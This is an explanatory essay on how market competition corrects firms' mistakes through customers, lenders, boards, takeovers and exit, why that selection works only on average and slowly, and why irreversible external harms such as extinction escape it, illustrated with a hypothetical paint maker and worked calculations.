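# How competition corrects firms' mistakes, and why irreversible harms escape correction

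## How can a market correct a firm's mistake?

Competition, in economics, is rivalry between firms for the same customers, workers and capital. Economists have long credited it with correcting bad management as well as holding prices down. A firm's profit is its revenue minus its costs, so a firm whose mistakes drive customers away earns less. If the mistakes continue, the firm shrinks or closes, and better-run firms take over its trade. This can happen even if no official finds the mistake and nobody understands it. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms survive or fail according to the profits they actually make, whatever mix of reasoning and luck produced those profits.

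Suppose a paint maker with a single plant on a river switches to a cheaper binder, the ingredient that holds paint to a wall, and the new paint flakes off within a year. The plant's waste also runs into the river and is killing a fish that lives nowhere else. The argument that competition corrects firms' mistakes fits the flaking paint very well.

### From a flaking wall to a closed plant

A firm's mistake can drive customers away, and its profit then falls faster than its sales. Suppose the firm sells a million cans a year at $30 each. Each can costs $18 in materials and wages, and the building, offices and loan interest cost another $10 million however many cans it sells, which leaves a profit of $2 million. If a fifth of the customers switch brands, the firm loses the $12 it would have made on each of 200,000 cans. That is $2.4 million, enough to turn its profit into a loss of $400,000.

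Correction depends on buyers finding out about the mistake, which can be hard when a product looks fine on the day of sale. In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic (2020) models a market where buyers cannot check quality before they pay and learn about a seller only from its public defects. After a defect, the seller's price and market value drop, then recover as long as no new defect appears. Using American vehicle recalls from 1978 to 2007, he estimates that reputation makes up about 8.3 percent of firm value. The drop in a firm's share price is often far larger than the direct cost of the recall. He cites an older estimate by Jarrell and Peltzman that it was twelve times as large.

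Even so, the penalty in his model is too weak. Welfare is about 26 percent of what it would be if contracts could specify how much care a firm takes, though that figure depends heavily on his assumptions about demand and the cost of care. The model also implies that a firm like the paint maker takes the least care just after a recall, because its reputation is already gone and a second recall can hardly lower the firm's value further.

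Lenders can also make a firm pay for its mistakes. Zhang, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do banks price production process failures?*, found that banks tend to charge more to firms that have recalled products, especially after severe recalls, and that product lawsuits rise and financial performance worsens after recalls. Makers of medical devices were an exception, since recalls in that business are often considered routine and lenders learn little about the borrower from them. If the paint maker owes $20 million and its interest rate rises by two percentage points, it pays another $400,000 a year in interest, which doubles its yearly loss to $800,000.

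Besides charging more for a loan, a bank can also enforce the terms of the loan contract. These contracts usually contain covenants, which are promises that guide or limit what the managers may do. Chicago Booth's *Lenders in Charge* explains that a broken covenant lets the creditor demand immediate repayment, even from a borrower that has never missed a payment. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, examined the filings of all American nonfinancial firms from 1996 to 2008 and found that between 10 and 20 percent reported a violation in any given year. After a violation, firms spent less on acquisitions and equipment and changed chief executives more often, and their operating results and share prices later improved. Firms often rebound after a bad year anyway, so the improvement alone is little evidence that lenders helped. Stronger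 evidence is that, between the violation and the improvement, lenders rewrote the loan agreements with tighter restrictions on what the firm could do.

Economists call this pressure market discipline. Customers, lenders, investors, rivals and courts make a firm's mistakes costly to the firm itself. The term can also refer more narrowly to the pressure capital markets put on borrowers. *Market Discipline* (Lane 1993) lists four conditions this narrower kind requires: capital markets are open, information about the borrower's existing debts is available, nobody expects a bailout, and the borrower responds to the market's signals. If a bank expects the government to rescue the paint maker, for example, it has little reason to charge the company more interest.

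Owners can also replace a firm's managers, and they seem to do this more often than economists once thought. Earlier research classified about 20 percent of chief executives' departures as forced. In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2020) instead estimated how often chief executives leave when performance is good, and attributed every departure above that rate to worse performance. By that measure, performance causes close to half of all departures, including many that earlier researchers had classified as voluntary. But boards are slow to act. They rely on recent results and ignore older ones, and they often watch a firm's performance for many years before dismissing its chief executive, so a manager who made a mistake may stay for years.

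If new managers do not fix the paint, a rival may buy the plant. Jovanovic notes that takeovers often follow recalls. The rival brings back the old binder, and the same workers and machines then make paint that stays on the wall. Economists call this reallocation, the movement of workers, capital and customers from worse-run firms to better-run ones. Reallocation also happens within a single company. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* reports that after breaking a loan covenant, firms cut jobs and close plants more often in their side businesses and at their less productive sites.

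If nobody wants the plant, it closes. Exit is the closure of a firm or plant, through bankruptcy or by choice. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) describe two ways losses can force it. A firm that covers its losses with past profits eventually uses them up, and investors stop funding a firm that needs outside money. With $2 million in the bank and losses of $800,000 a year, the paint maker can keep operating for two and a half years. If its bank calls in its loans, it could run out of money within weeks.

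Closures are common. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Summary* (2026), about 310,000 American workplaces closed for good in the second quarter of 2025, and some 323,000 new ones opened in the first quarter of 2026. Only about a third of the workplaces that opened in 2013 were still operating ten years later, the bureau reported in *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024). In the first quarter of 2026, 5.8 million jobs were lost at workplaces that shrank and 1.5 million at workplaces that closed. These figures cover every cause, including retirements and bad luck, so they show how much turnover there is but not how much of it corrects mistakes.

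Finally, the other paint makers can see what worked and copy it. Alchian thought imitation was the natural response to uncertainty. Managers who cannot calculate the best course can still see which firms are doing well and copy what those firms have in common. Many customary business rules, such as a standard markup, may have begun this way. There is some evidence that good practice spreads. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, surveyed about 35,000 American factories in 2010 and again in 2015, and found signs of learning from neighbours when a very large new plant arrived. But good practice does not spread automatically. *Competition and Management Upgrading* reports experiments in Ethiopia in which researchers told firms either that their rivals had received management training or that foreign competitors would soon have easier access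 to the market. The researchers found no evidence that the news led the firms to improve their own management.

### Learning and replacement

These channels can correct a mistake in two ways, which are easy to confuse because they can produce the same result. A firm may survive and change what it does, or better firms may replace worse ones without any firm changing.

Suppose two paint makers share a market equally. One sells paint that lasts ten years and the other sells paint that lasts two, so the average can of paint lasts six years. If the second firm learns to match its rival, the average rises to ten. If it learns nothing but shrinks to a tenth of the market, the average still rises to 9.2. Someone looking only at the averages could not easily tell which had happened. The second case is called market selection. Profitable firms grow while unprofitable ones shrink or close, whatever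 their managers intended.

Learning requires somebody inside the firm to recognize the mistake. Alchian doubted that trial and error often achieves this, because a firm can learn from a trial only if it can classify it as a success or a failure. If the paint maker changes its binder in March and sales drop the following spring, when house building has also slumped, the firm can't easily tell whether the binder was to blame. Replacement doesn't require anyone to identify the cause, but it does require a better firm to exist already. As Blume and Easley point out, selection can only work on kinds of behaviour that are present in the economy. If every paint maker has switched to the cheap binder, customers will still get paint made with it after one of them closes.

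Backus (2020), in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, investigated which process matters more. Studies have repeatedly found that firms facing more competition are more productive. This could be because competition makes firms improve, which he calls a treatment effect, or because it drives out the weak ones, a selection effect. He studied ready-mix concrete, which starts to harden in the truck and so cannot travel far. The United States therefore has hundreds of separate local markets for nearly the same product, some much more competitive than others. The census of manufacturers also recorded output in cubic yards, so he could avoid mistaking high prices for high productivity.

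About a third of the plants in his data disappeared between one five-year census and the next, so any effect of selection should have been detectable. Yet he found no evidence that selection or reallocation was stronger in more competitive markets. Competition affected productivity directly, through changes inside the plants. Earlier work on the same industry had found that less productive plants were more likely to close, but tougher competition did not strengthen this tendency enough to explain the productivity gap between markets. These results come from one industry with an unusually uniform product and may not hold for paint or other products, but they are a reason not to judge market correction by the number of firms that fail.

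### What the argument claims, and the fish

The claim to be tested has three parts. First, markets reward good management over time, so a better-run firm can expect to earn more and grow, though perhaps only after some years. Second, they do so only on average. A bad paint maker may get lucky, and a good one may fail when its largest customer does. Third, correction doesn't undo what has already happened. Closing the bad paint maker's plant prevents it from making more bad paint, but doesn't repair the walls already painted with it.

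That last part hardly matters with walls, because the owner can scrape off the flakes and repaint, and a refund plus some compensation for the trouble covers most of the loss. It matters more with the fish, for two separate reasons.

One reason a market may not correct a mistake is that the loss falls on nobody who deals with the firm. An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's action that falls on people who are not party to its dealings. In an MIT lecture, Gruber (2024) gives a standard example close to the paint maker's case, in which a steel plant's sludge floats downstream and kills fish. The fishermen earn less, but the plant's owner pays nothing. The cost to the firm is then lower than the cost to society, and the firm produces too much. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, adds that the people affected can sometimes bargain for a better outcome if it is clear who owns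 what, but biodiversity has no well-defined owner. Gruber's fishermen lose income and so have a reason to complain, but nobody loses money over a small fish that nobody catches. The paint maker's customers see nothing wrong with the paint, its profit does not fall, and its bank has no reason to worry about the loan.

The other reason is that the loss may be permanent. A harm is irreversible if nobody can restore what was lost at an acceptable cost within a relevant time, and nothing else is a close substitute for it. Extinction is the plainest example. The Scioto madtom was a small nocturnal catfish that lived in one short section of Big Darby Creek in Ohio. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Noturus trautmani*, people collected only 18 of them, and the last confirmed sighting was in 1957. The federal government listed the species as endangered in 1975 and has since declared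 it extinct, according to the Ohio Department of Natural Resources' *Scioto madtom declared extinct*. The exact cause is unknown, but silt, industrial discharge and farm runoff probably all contributed, so there may never have been a single responsible firm for a market to correct.

In the imaginary river example, if the plant closes because its paint flakes, it will also stop releasing waste into the river, though not because the waste harmed the fish. It is unclear whether any fish will be left by then, or whether anything could have given the firm a reason to stop sooner.

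## Why should competition favour well-managed firms?

The paint maker's closure followed from the assumptions that bad paint costs its maker money and that a firm that loses money shrinks while a better one grows. Both are easy to grant in an invented example, but economists have argued since 1950 over whether they hold in general and how much follows from them if they do. In this argument, a well-managed firm is one that makes more profit than its rivals, whether or not that profit reflects any benefit to society.

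### Survival by profit

Alchian explained selection with an imaginary road trip. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago, each picking a road at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If the stations move to another road, the drivers stranded on it can set off again, so the traffic moves too, even though no traveller has changed route. An economist who knows where the gasoline is can therefore predict the traffic without knowing anything about the drivers.

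Profit plays the role of the gasoline because it decides whether a firm survives. Alchian applied the idea to wages. Suppose wages rise, and every manager says in a survey that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happened to use few workers per machine now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive. The industry's average number of workers per machine therefore falls, even though no individual firm has responded to the higher wages.

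The standard for survival is relative. In Alchian's account, profits go to firms that are better than their actual competitors. If one company's paint lasts three years and everyone else's lasts two, the three-year paint wins, even if a ten-year paint is possible and nobody has thought of it.

He was wary of claiming more, partly because he doubted that a manager can follow the instruction to "maximize profits" when the future is uncertain. Suppose one binder will probably earn the paint maker $3 million but might lose it $5 million, while another will earn between $1 million and $2 million. It may be clear afterwards which would have earned more, but the manager has to choose between two overlapping ranges of outcomes, and his choice depends on his taste for risk as well as on the amounts.

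### From better than rivals to as good as possible

Other economists soon made stronger claims. Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that where firms compete actively, the survivors will be those that have come close to the best possible position, through luck or skill. He concluded that economists could then predict what an industry would do as if every firm knew how to earn the most in the long run. He limited the claim to competitive industries, excluding isolated monopolies.

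Milton Friedman gave the argument its best-known form in 1953, in a passage that Blume and Easley (2002) quote in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*. He argued that a business whose behaviour happens to match informed profit maximization will prosper and gain the resources to expand. Any other business tends to lose resources, and only money from outside can keep it going. He thought this selection made it reasonable to assume that firms maximize profit, whether their behaviour came from calculation, habit or chance.

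*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* points out that Alchian's version is much milder than Friedman's. Alchian's allows for an industry of mediocre firms in which the least mediocre does best, whereas in Friedman's, competition eventually delivers something close to the best there is. For Friedman's version to hold, some firm has to hit on the best behaviour, that behaviour has to stay the best for long enough to matter, and the firm has to turn its extra profit into growth.

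Sidney Winter studied these gaps in his doctoral work, published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). He built simple models of an industry in which firms follow fixed habits and the market selects among them. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalled that Friedman's conclusion had turned out to depend on several important assumptions that Friedman never mentioned.

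Winter and Richard Nelson later built a general theory around the sorting process in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, firms have certain abilities and rules of thumb at any given time and search for better ones, and the most profitable firms tend to drive the others out of business. Firms fund their growth from retained earnings, the profits that owners leave in the business. According to Blume and Easley's survey, Nelson and Winter found that Friedman's conclusion does hold if prices stay fixed and every firm can use the same technology. The same way of running a firm is then the most profitable every year, and the firms that use it come to dominate the industry.

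### The arithmetic of selection

Even under those conditions, selection can take a long time. If a market contains several types of firm, each growing at its own steady rate, a type's share of the market changes each year by a simple rule:

new share = old share × (1 + the type's growth rate) ÷ (1 + the market's average growth rate)

The average growth rate weights each type by its current share. A type's share rises when the type grows faster than the average and falls when it grows more slowly, even if it is still growing.

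Suppose well-run firms start with 10 percent of a market and grow 5 percent a year, while the rest grow 2 percent. The market as a whole grows 2.3 percent in the first year, so the well-run firms' share rises to 10 × 1.05 ÷ 1.023, or 10.26 percent, a change too small for a customer to notice.

As a group, the well-run firms start at one-ninth the size of the rest, and each year that ratio grows by a factor of 1.05 ÷ 1.02, or about 1.0294. They reach half the market when the ratio has grown ninefold, which takes ln 9 ÷ ln 1.0294 years, or about 76. Their share is only 13 percent after ten years and 32 percent after fifty. Getting from half the market to nine-tenths takes another 76 years.

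The time depends mostly on the gap between the two growth rates:

| Well-run firms' yearly growth | Other firms' yearly growth | Years to go from 10% to 50% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 225 |
| 5% | 2% | 76 |
| 12% | 2% | 23 |
| 5% | −5% | 22 |

The last row resembles the flaking paint example, where the worse firm is losing customers. In the 76-year case, no firm has to fail. The other firms have grown to four and a half times their original size by the time the well-run firms have half the market. If the well-run firms start with 1 percent of the market instead of 10, they need about 159 years to reach half, rather than 76.

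These sums take the growth rates as given, but a firm's growth depends on both how much profit it makes and what its owners do with it. Suppose a well-run paint maker turns every dollar of capital into $1.10 over a year, and its owner keeps 92 percent of the proceeds in the business. The firm's capital grows 1.2 percent. A worse-run rival turns each dollar into only $1.06, but its owner keeps 97 percent in the business, so its capital grows 2.8 percent. If this continues, the worse-run firm takes over. Blume and Easley prove more generally that a patient owner, who reinvests more, can make up for inferior management, so selection reliably favours the more profitable firm only when owners are about equally patient.

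### When growth changes prices

The economist Tjalling Koopmans raised a different objection in 1957. He argued that if selection is the reason for believing that firms maximize profit, economists ought to put selection into their models instead of assuming its result. This matters because when a successful type of firm grows, it sells more of whatever it makes, and the price may fall. Behaviour that was the most profitable when few firms followed it may not be when many do. Nelson and Winter also noticed this difficulty, though they did not work through its consequences for a whole economy.

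In Blume and Easley's basic model, each owner has one firm and can invest nowhere else. Firms buy materials in one period and sell the finished goods in the next, and there are no loans or outside investors. Some of their results support Friedman. Among firms with the same technology and equally patient owners, only the most profitable last. And if the economy settles into a steady state in which every technology is in use, the outcome is as efficient as in the textbook account of competition.

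But the market may never settle. In one example, two firms make two goods that people like to use together, say paint and primer. One firm makes mostly paint and the other makes almost nothing but primer. If the paint firm has too much capital, it makes more paint than people have primer for, the price of paint drops sharply, and the firm takes a heavy loss. In the next period there is too little paint and too much primer, so the primer firm takes the loss.

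Whether these swings die out depends on how readily buyers substitute one good for the other. In Blume and Easley's example, the swings persist if a 10 percent change in relative prices shifts the proportions people buy by less than about 4 percent. In one such case, the paint firm would hold 53 percent of the capital under the efficient arrangement. If the two firms start out equal, the paint firm's share in the model is 61 percent in the next period, then 39, 84 and 36. The economy never produces the right mix of goods, even though both firms manage their own production well.

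A second example is worse for the selection argument, because the wasteful firms win. It adds two firms that waste material to the original two specialists. From 100 units of material, one of the wasteful firms makes 30 units of paint and 70 of primer. The specialists could split the same material and make 30 of paint and 76 of primer. An efficient economy would use only the specialists, but when buyers want the two goods in nearly fixed proportions, the specialists disappear and the wasteful firms survive. Blume and Easley also simulated an entrepreneur bringing the better way of making paint to an economy that had only the wasteful firms. She loses all her capital, even if she starts with a third of the economy's total.

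A likely reason is that losses compound. If a firm's capital falls by half in one period and grows by 60 percent in the next, the firm ends up with 80 percent of what it started with, even though its average gain is 5 percent. The wasteful firms make a more even mix of paint and primer than the specialists do, so a swing in prices probably hurts them less. If the specialists merged, they could move capital between the two goods as needed, and the wasteful firms would disappear.

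These examples show that selection can fail, but they provide little evidence of how often it does. They depend on goods that are poor substitutes for each other and owners who can invest only in their own firms. Two brands of house paint are close substitutes, and a paint company can usually borrow. The argument that competition favours well-managed firms is therefore stronger for paint than for an industry whose products are only useful together.

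### A profit-maximizer that is sure to fail

Prices can undermine selection even when everyone knows future prices. Uncertain profits raise a separate problem. Dutta and Radner (1999) analysed it in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* for a firm whose earnings vary randomly and which fails if it runs out of cash.

Dutta and Radner define such a firm's profit as the sum of the dividends its owners can expect to receive, with later dividends discounted at the market rate of interest. A profit-maximizing manager makes that sum as large as possible. Total earnings would not work as a measure, because a firm could maximize them by never paying its owners anything.

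The manager has to decide how much cash to keep in the firm. An extra dollar helps protect the firm against a run of losses, and when it has very little cash, that protection is worth more than a dollar paid out today. The more cash the firm has, the less another dollar adds to its safety, and at some point the owners would be better off having the money themselves. So the best policy is to pay no dividends until cash reaches a certain ceiling, then pay anything above it to the owners.

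The ceiling guarantees that the firm will eventually fail. However well it has done, it never holds more than a fixed amount of cash, and sooner or later a run of bad years will be long enough to use that up. For example, a firm with a constant 1 percent chance of failing each year has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting five centuries. In the model, the chance of failure varies with the firm's cash, but eventual failure is still certain, and the expected time until it happens is finite.

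A more cautious firm can have a better chance of surviving. Suppose the paint maker expects to earn $2 million a year, with a standard deviation of $3 million (a measure of how far its earnings typically stray from the average). It pays its owners a steady $1 million a year and keeps the rest. If it starts with $5 million in the bank, Dutta and Radner's formula gives it a 67 percent chance of surviving forever. If it starts with $10 million, the chance is 89 percent. Its cash tends to build up over time, so bad years become less dangerous.

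Dutta and Radner argue that a firm that deliberately pays out less than it could can still attract investors if it is productive enough. Suppose investors require dividends worth $1.10 today for every dollar they put in. A firm that could provide at most $1.10 has to maximize profit to get any money. If a firm could provide $1.30, its manager can satisfy investors while keeping a larger cushion than profit maximization calls for. Since some firms with larger cushions survive and all the profit maximizers fail, practically all the old firms will eventually be ones that did not maximize profit, even if new maximizers keep entering the market.

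That result is a serious problem for Friedman's use of selection, since it breaks the link between surviving and maximizing. It is less of a problem for the idea that markets reward good management. The maximizing firm fails in the end, but by the model's own measure its owners could expect to get more out of it than they would from any other policy. The failure may also be a very long way off. And the model leaves out takeovers, which could remove a manager who hoards cash; Dutta and Radner say that including them may or may not change the result much. The model does give a reason to be careful about treating a firm's age as proof that its managers did the most profitable thing. (Luck is another: Alchian cites a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel in which some coin-tossing contests last a thousand years.)

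### What investors add

Friedman's argument allowed outside money to keep a badly run firm in business, so investors' beliefs matter. If every investor could foresee each firm's returns, none would put money into an inferior one. Blume and Easley note that this makes the selection argument true but empty, because bad firms never get started and the market has nothing to correct. If some investors are wrong, a bad firm survives for as long as its backers have money, and the selection argument depends on whether competition takes wealth away from people with mistaken beliefs.

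A market is complete when people can trade claims on every possible future, such as a dollar payable only if house building slumps next spring. Competition in such a market favours traders with correct beliefs. If all traders are equally patient and at least one of them has correct beliefs, those with wrong beliefs eventually lose their wealth, as Blume and Easley explain in their survey. Alvaro Sandroni proved a version of this result in 2000, and Blume and Easley extended it in 2006.

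For example, suppose Ann and Ben bet repeatedly on a coin. Ann correctly believes that it is fair, while Ben thinks it lands heads 70 percent of the time. Before each toss, they each divide all their money between heads and tails according to their beliefs, and the winning bets share the pot. After one head and one tail, Ben's wealth relative to Ann's has fallen by 16 percent, because 0.7 × 0.3 is only 84 percent of 0.5 × 0.5. If they start with equal wealth and 100 tosses produce 50 heads, Ann ends up about 6,000 times richer than Ben. Ben gains on Ann when the coin lands heads, but his losses on tails more than offset those gains. If Ben were the only person willing to finance a bad paint maker, his losses would soon leave it needing another backer.

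Complete markets let investors bet against every mistaken belief. Real markets offer far fewer bets. Nobody can easily buy a claim that pays out if a particular binder flakes, for example. When some bets are missing, optimists may push the price of an asset so high that well-informed investors sensibly decide to spend more now and save less. Their share of the wealth then shrinks, and the optimists may come to dominate the market.

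Blume and Easley give an example with two investors and a wasteful firm. One investor always forecasts the prices that would prevail if everyone were rational. The other follows a fixed rule that puts an eighth of his money into the wasteful firm. The forecaster ends up with all the wealth only if he starts with more than 99.94 percent of it. His forecasts would be right if everyone were like him, but the other investor's money changes the prices. An investor who could also predict the effects of everyone else's errors would do better, though Blume and Easley doubt it is reasonable to assume such a person exists.

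### What selection can still do

Competition can select only from the behaviours that firms try, and trial and error may not lead any firm to the best one. Alchian compared trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. If it only ever climbs, it can reach the top of the rock it is on, but it might have to go down first to reach the top of the mound.

Among the behaviours that firms try, competition favours the more profitable ones. The case for this is strongest when firms make similar products, their owners are about equally patient, and the more profitable kind of firm stays more profitable as it grows. Better management then tends to spread, though it may not spread far in any given decade. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes models by Carroll and Harrison (1994) in which competition among organizations takes a very long time to settle and stronger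 strategies often fail to displace weaker ones that gained a large enough foothold early on.

Competition therefore works much faster when the gap between firms is large. A firm whose paint flakes within a year may lose a fifth of its customers almost at once. If the paint lasts nine years instead of ten, the firm might grow only a fraction of a percentage point more slowly. At that rate the better paint could take centuries to win half the market, and the firms would probably be making other products by then.

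## Why does the argument hold on average and not for each firm?

The last calculation used constant growth rates. A real firm's profit varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to its management, such as the weather or a large customer's bankruptcy. If this variation is large compared with what good management adds, one firm's results are weak evidence of how well it is run, though the results of many firms together may be strong evidence. Alchian's predictions were also about whole industries rather than individual firms.

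### How luck hides skill

Of two hypothetical paint makers, the better-run one earns an average profit of $6 million a year and the other earns $2 million. Each firm's annual profit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20 million, so in about a third of years it is more than $20 million above or below its average. The two firms' profits vary independently of each other.

In a single year, the better firm's expected lead is $4 million. But the lead depends on both firms' luck, so its standard deviation is about $28 million (20 × √2). The better firm therefore comes out ahead only 56 percent of the time. Over several years the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of years, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root, because good and bad years partly cancel. After n years, the better firm has earned more in total with probability

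Φ(4n ÷ 28.3√n) = Φ(0.141 × √n)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its middle. The probability is 67 percent after ten years and 92 percent after a hundred. An investor who backs whichever firm earned more over the past decade will pick the worse one a third of the time, and it would take about 135 years of accounts to get that down to one time in twenty.

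Comparing groups of firms gives an answer much sooner. With 1,000 firms of each kind, the gap between the two groups' averages has an expected value of $4 million and a standard deviation of only $0.9 million, so the better group is almost always ahead after one year.

That certainty depends on the firms' luck being independent. Suppose all the better-run firms buy resin from one supplier and all the others buy from another, and half the variance in each firm's profit comes from its supplier's troubles. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) The shared half doesn't average out within a group, so the better group's chance of being ahead after a year falls to 58 percent, even with a million firms in each group.

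If a fraction ρ of the variance is common to a group of n firms, their average is only as reliable as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent firms. When ρ is one-half, 1,000 firms are worth two. Even a small common element does a lot of damage:

| What is compared | Chance that the better side is ahead |
|---|---|
| One firm of each kind, 1 year | 56% |
| One firm of each kind, 10 years | 67% |
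| One firm of each kind, 100 years | 92% |
| 1,000 firms of each kind, 1 year, independent luck | over 99.99% |
| The same, with 1% of the variance shared within each group | 91% |
| The same, with half the variance shared within each group | 58% |

A shock that hits both groups equally, such as a slump in house building, may close many firms, but it does not distort the comparison because it cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's.

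### Two million coin-tossers

A firm can last a long time by luck, so it can be a mistake to treat its age as evidence that it is well run. Borel's coin-tossing contest, which Alchian borrowed, illustrates this. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the player who won the first toss has lost his lead. The game takes no skill, yet Alchian reports that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs.

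The standard approximation for a random walk, a running total of independent steps up and down, gives similar numbers. The share of pairs still playing after N tosses is about √(2 ÷ πN). Half the pairs drop out at the second toss, and only about 4,700 of the original million are left at the end of the first day. After ten years, or about 105 million tosses, 78 pairs are left, and after a thousand years 8 are left, a little below Alchian's figures. The difference would disappear if each round took two tosses, one by each player, since the formula then gives 110 and 11.

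The surviving pairs also look more secure over time. A pair that has lasted ten years has a 71 percent chance of lasting another ten, and a pair that has lasted a thousand years has a 99.5 percent chance of lasting another ten years. The leader in such an old pair is usually so far ahead that he is unlikely to fall back to even soon, and his descendants might well believe that the lead comes from a family method.

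Alchian concluded that a firm's survival for a hundred years proves nothing until we know how many firms started at the same time, and how large, risky and frequent their decisions were. He added that someone might reasonably complain that the world has fewer old firms than luck alone would produce.

Recent data on firm survival look at least partly like Borel's game. *Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) treats a firm that barely breaks even as a coin-tosser. The firm's cash is as likely to rise as to fall, and the firm closes when the cash runs out. The paper reports that American workplaces disappear according to the same square-root rule. Whole firms last longer, because a firm with several workplaces survives until the last one closes. For them, a tenfold increase in age roughly halves the number still operating. But a failure rate that falls with age is weak evidence for luck,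 because it would also appear if badly run firms closed early and left the good ones behind.

By contrast, *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) found that old companies listed on the stock market disappeared at about the same rate as young ones. It covered more than 25,000 companies in North America between 1950 and 2009, and half of any group were gone in about a decade. If that rate held, one company in 1,024, or about 24 out of 25,000, would last a century, even if all of them were equally well managed.

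Fast growth isn't much better evidence of skill than long survival. *With Leverage, the Gambler is Not the One Who Gets Ruined* (2026) describes a finance company that makes only fair bets, on which it gains nothing on average, and never stakes more than it has. Its chance of growing eightfold before going bankrupt is at most one in eight, so a company that manages it looks skilled. But borrowing can raise the chance of fast growth. A company with $1 million that borrows $3 million and stakes all $4 million on a fair coin toss has an even chance of ending up with $5 million after repaying the loan (ignoring interest). Without borrowing, its chance of growing fivefold would be at most one in five. If it loses the toss, its lenders bear most of the loss.

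Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, compared the records of American companies from 1965 to 2008 with those that a purely random process would produce. More companies stayed near the top for a long time than luck could explain. But luck alone also produced enough apparent stars to fool many observers, so researchers who want to learn from great companies need a very strict standard for choosing them. Wiggins and Ruefli (2002), in *Sustained competitive advantage*, followed 6,772 firms in 40 industries over 25 years and found that only a small minority performed exceptionally well, and very few of those did so for long.

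### When the oldest firms are not the best

A firm that has survived more rounds of competition is usually more likely to be good, but Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found an exception in *When More Selection is Worse*. In their model, half of 50 firms are skilled, and skill adds one point to a firm's performance. The rest is luck. In each period, the worst-performing tenth of the firms close and new ones replace them.

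If every firm's luck is redrawn each period, the share of skilled firms keeps rising, because a firm must pass many separate tests to survive. But some luck lasts, as when a founder picks a site that later turns out to be next to a motorway. If a firm draws its luck only once, when it opens, it faces a single test, and the standard for passing rises as weaker firms are replaced.

How likely a high-scoring firm is to be skilled depends on how common extreme luck is. If luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, 76 percent of the firms that score above 1 are skilled, as are 94 percent of those that score above 3. If luck has a long tail, so that extreme luck is not especially rare, the skilled share can fall as scores rise. With the long-tailed distribution in the paper's simulations, it is 67 percent above a score of 1, 59 percent above 3 and 53 percent above 10, because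 one point of skill makes little difference to a firm that got nine points from luck. In those simulations, firms that had lasted 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had lasted 20.

The share of skilled firms falls only if the level of performance needed to survive keeps rising rather than staying fixed. Average performance rises throughout, so customers may have nothing to complain about. But the decline is a problem for anyone trying to learn from the survivors. Alchian's managers, who copy whatever successful firms have in common, might do better to copy middle-aged firms.

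### Closing a good firm and keeping a bad one

When luck makes it hard to tell how skilled a firm is, a market can mistakenly close a good firm or keep a bad one. In *Evolutionary Theory and the Current Economic Crisis*, Stiglitz compares competition to a screening test, drawing on work he and the economist Raaj Sah published from 1985 onwards. A stricter test closes more bad firms, but also more good ones.

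The way lending decisions are organized affects whether rejecting good firms or funding bad ones is the more common error. Suppose each loan officer and each superior independently approves 80 percent of good firms and 30 percent of bad ones. If a firm can apply to two banks and needs only one officer to agree, 96 percent of good firms and 51 percent of bad ones get a loan. If it needs approval from both an officer and the officer's superior at a single bank, those shares fall to 64 percent and 9 percent. A decentralized market resembles the first arrangement, while central planning resembles the second.

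Giving firms a second chance also saves good firms but keeps more bad ones. Suppose an industry has 800 good firms and 200 bad ones, and a test fails 10% of the good firms and 60% of the bad ones. Closing every firm that fails once removes 80 good firms and 120 bad ones. Closing only those that fail twice removes 8 good firms and 72 bad ones. The second chance therefore saves 72 good firms but keeps 48 more bad ones, so it is worth giving if losing a good firm does at least two-thirds as much harm as keeping a bad one. This assumes that the two tests are independent, and two bad years in the same recession are far from independent.

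Stiglitz's main example is South Korea, where a financial crisis began in 1997 and interest rates shot up. He cites a study that found firms facing bankruptcy had been no less profitable or productive than other firms beforehand. Their mistake was borrowing too much. In his view, they should have fired the chief financial officer, since the rest of the business was working well. He argues that recessions are especially hard on young firms, which have little cash even when their prospects are good. Closing a good firm is expensive to reverse, because its staff have scattered and somebody would have to rebuild the workforce and its working habits.

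Other evidence supports part of this account. Bongini, Ferri and Hahm (2000), in *Corporate Bankruptcy in Korea*, found that listed companies had carried heavy debts before the crisis whether or not they were profitable and growing, and that debt made bankruptcy more likely. They concluded that not only healthy firms survive such a crisis.

Lim and Hahn (2004), in *Bankruptcy Policy Reform and Total Factor Productivity Dynamics in Korea*, find more mixed evidence among firms that entered court rehabilitation, a procedure meant to rescue a business rather than close it. Firms that entered in 1997 had been about 13 percent less productive than solvent firms in each of the two previous years. Those that entered between 1998 and 2000 had shown no clear weakness until around the time they failed, which fits Stiglitz's account better. But the courts had changed their rules in early 1998 to consider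 whether a firm was worth more in operation than broken up. The later group may therefore look stronger partly because judges had become better at picking firms worth saving, so the comparison can't establish how many of the firms that failed in the crisis were good ones.

Before the reform, Korea often made the opposite error. Courts could admit a large firm because of its output or number of employees, even if its productivity had been falling for years, and government subsidies kept other firms in business.

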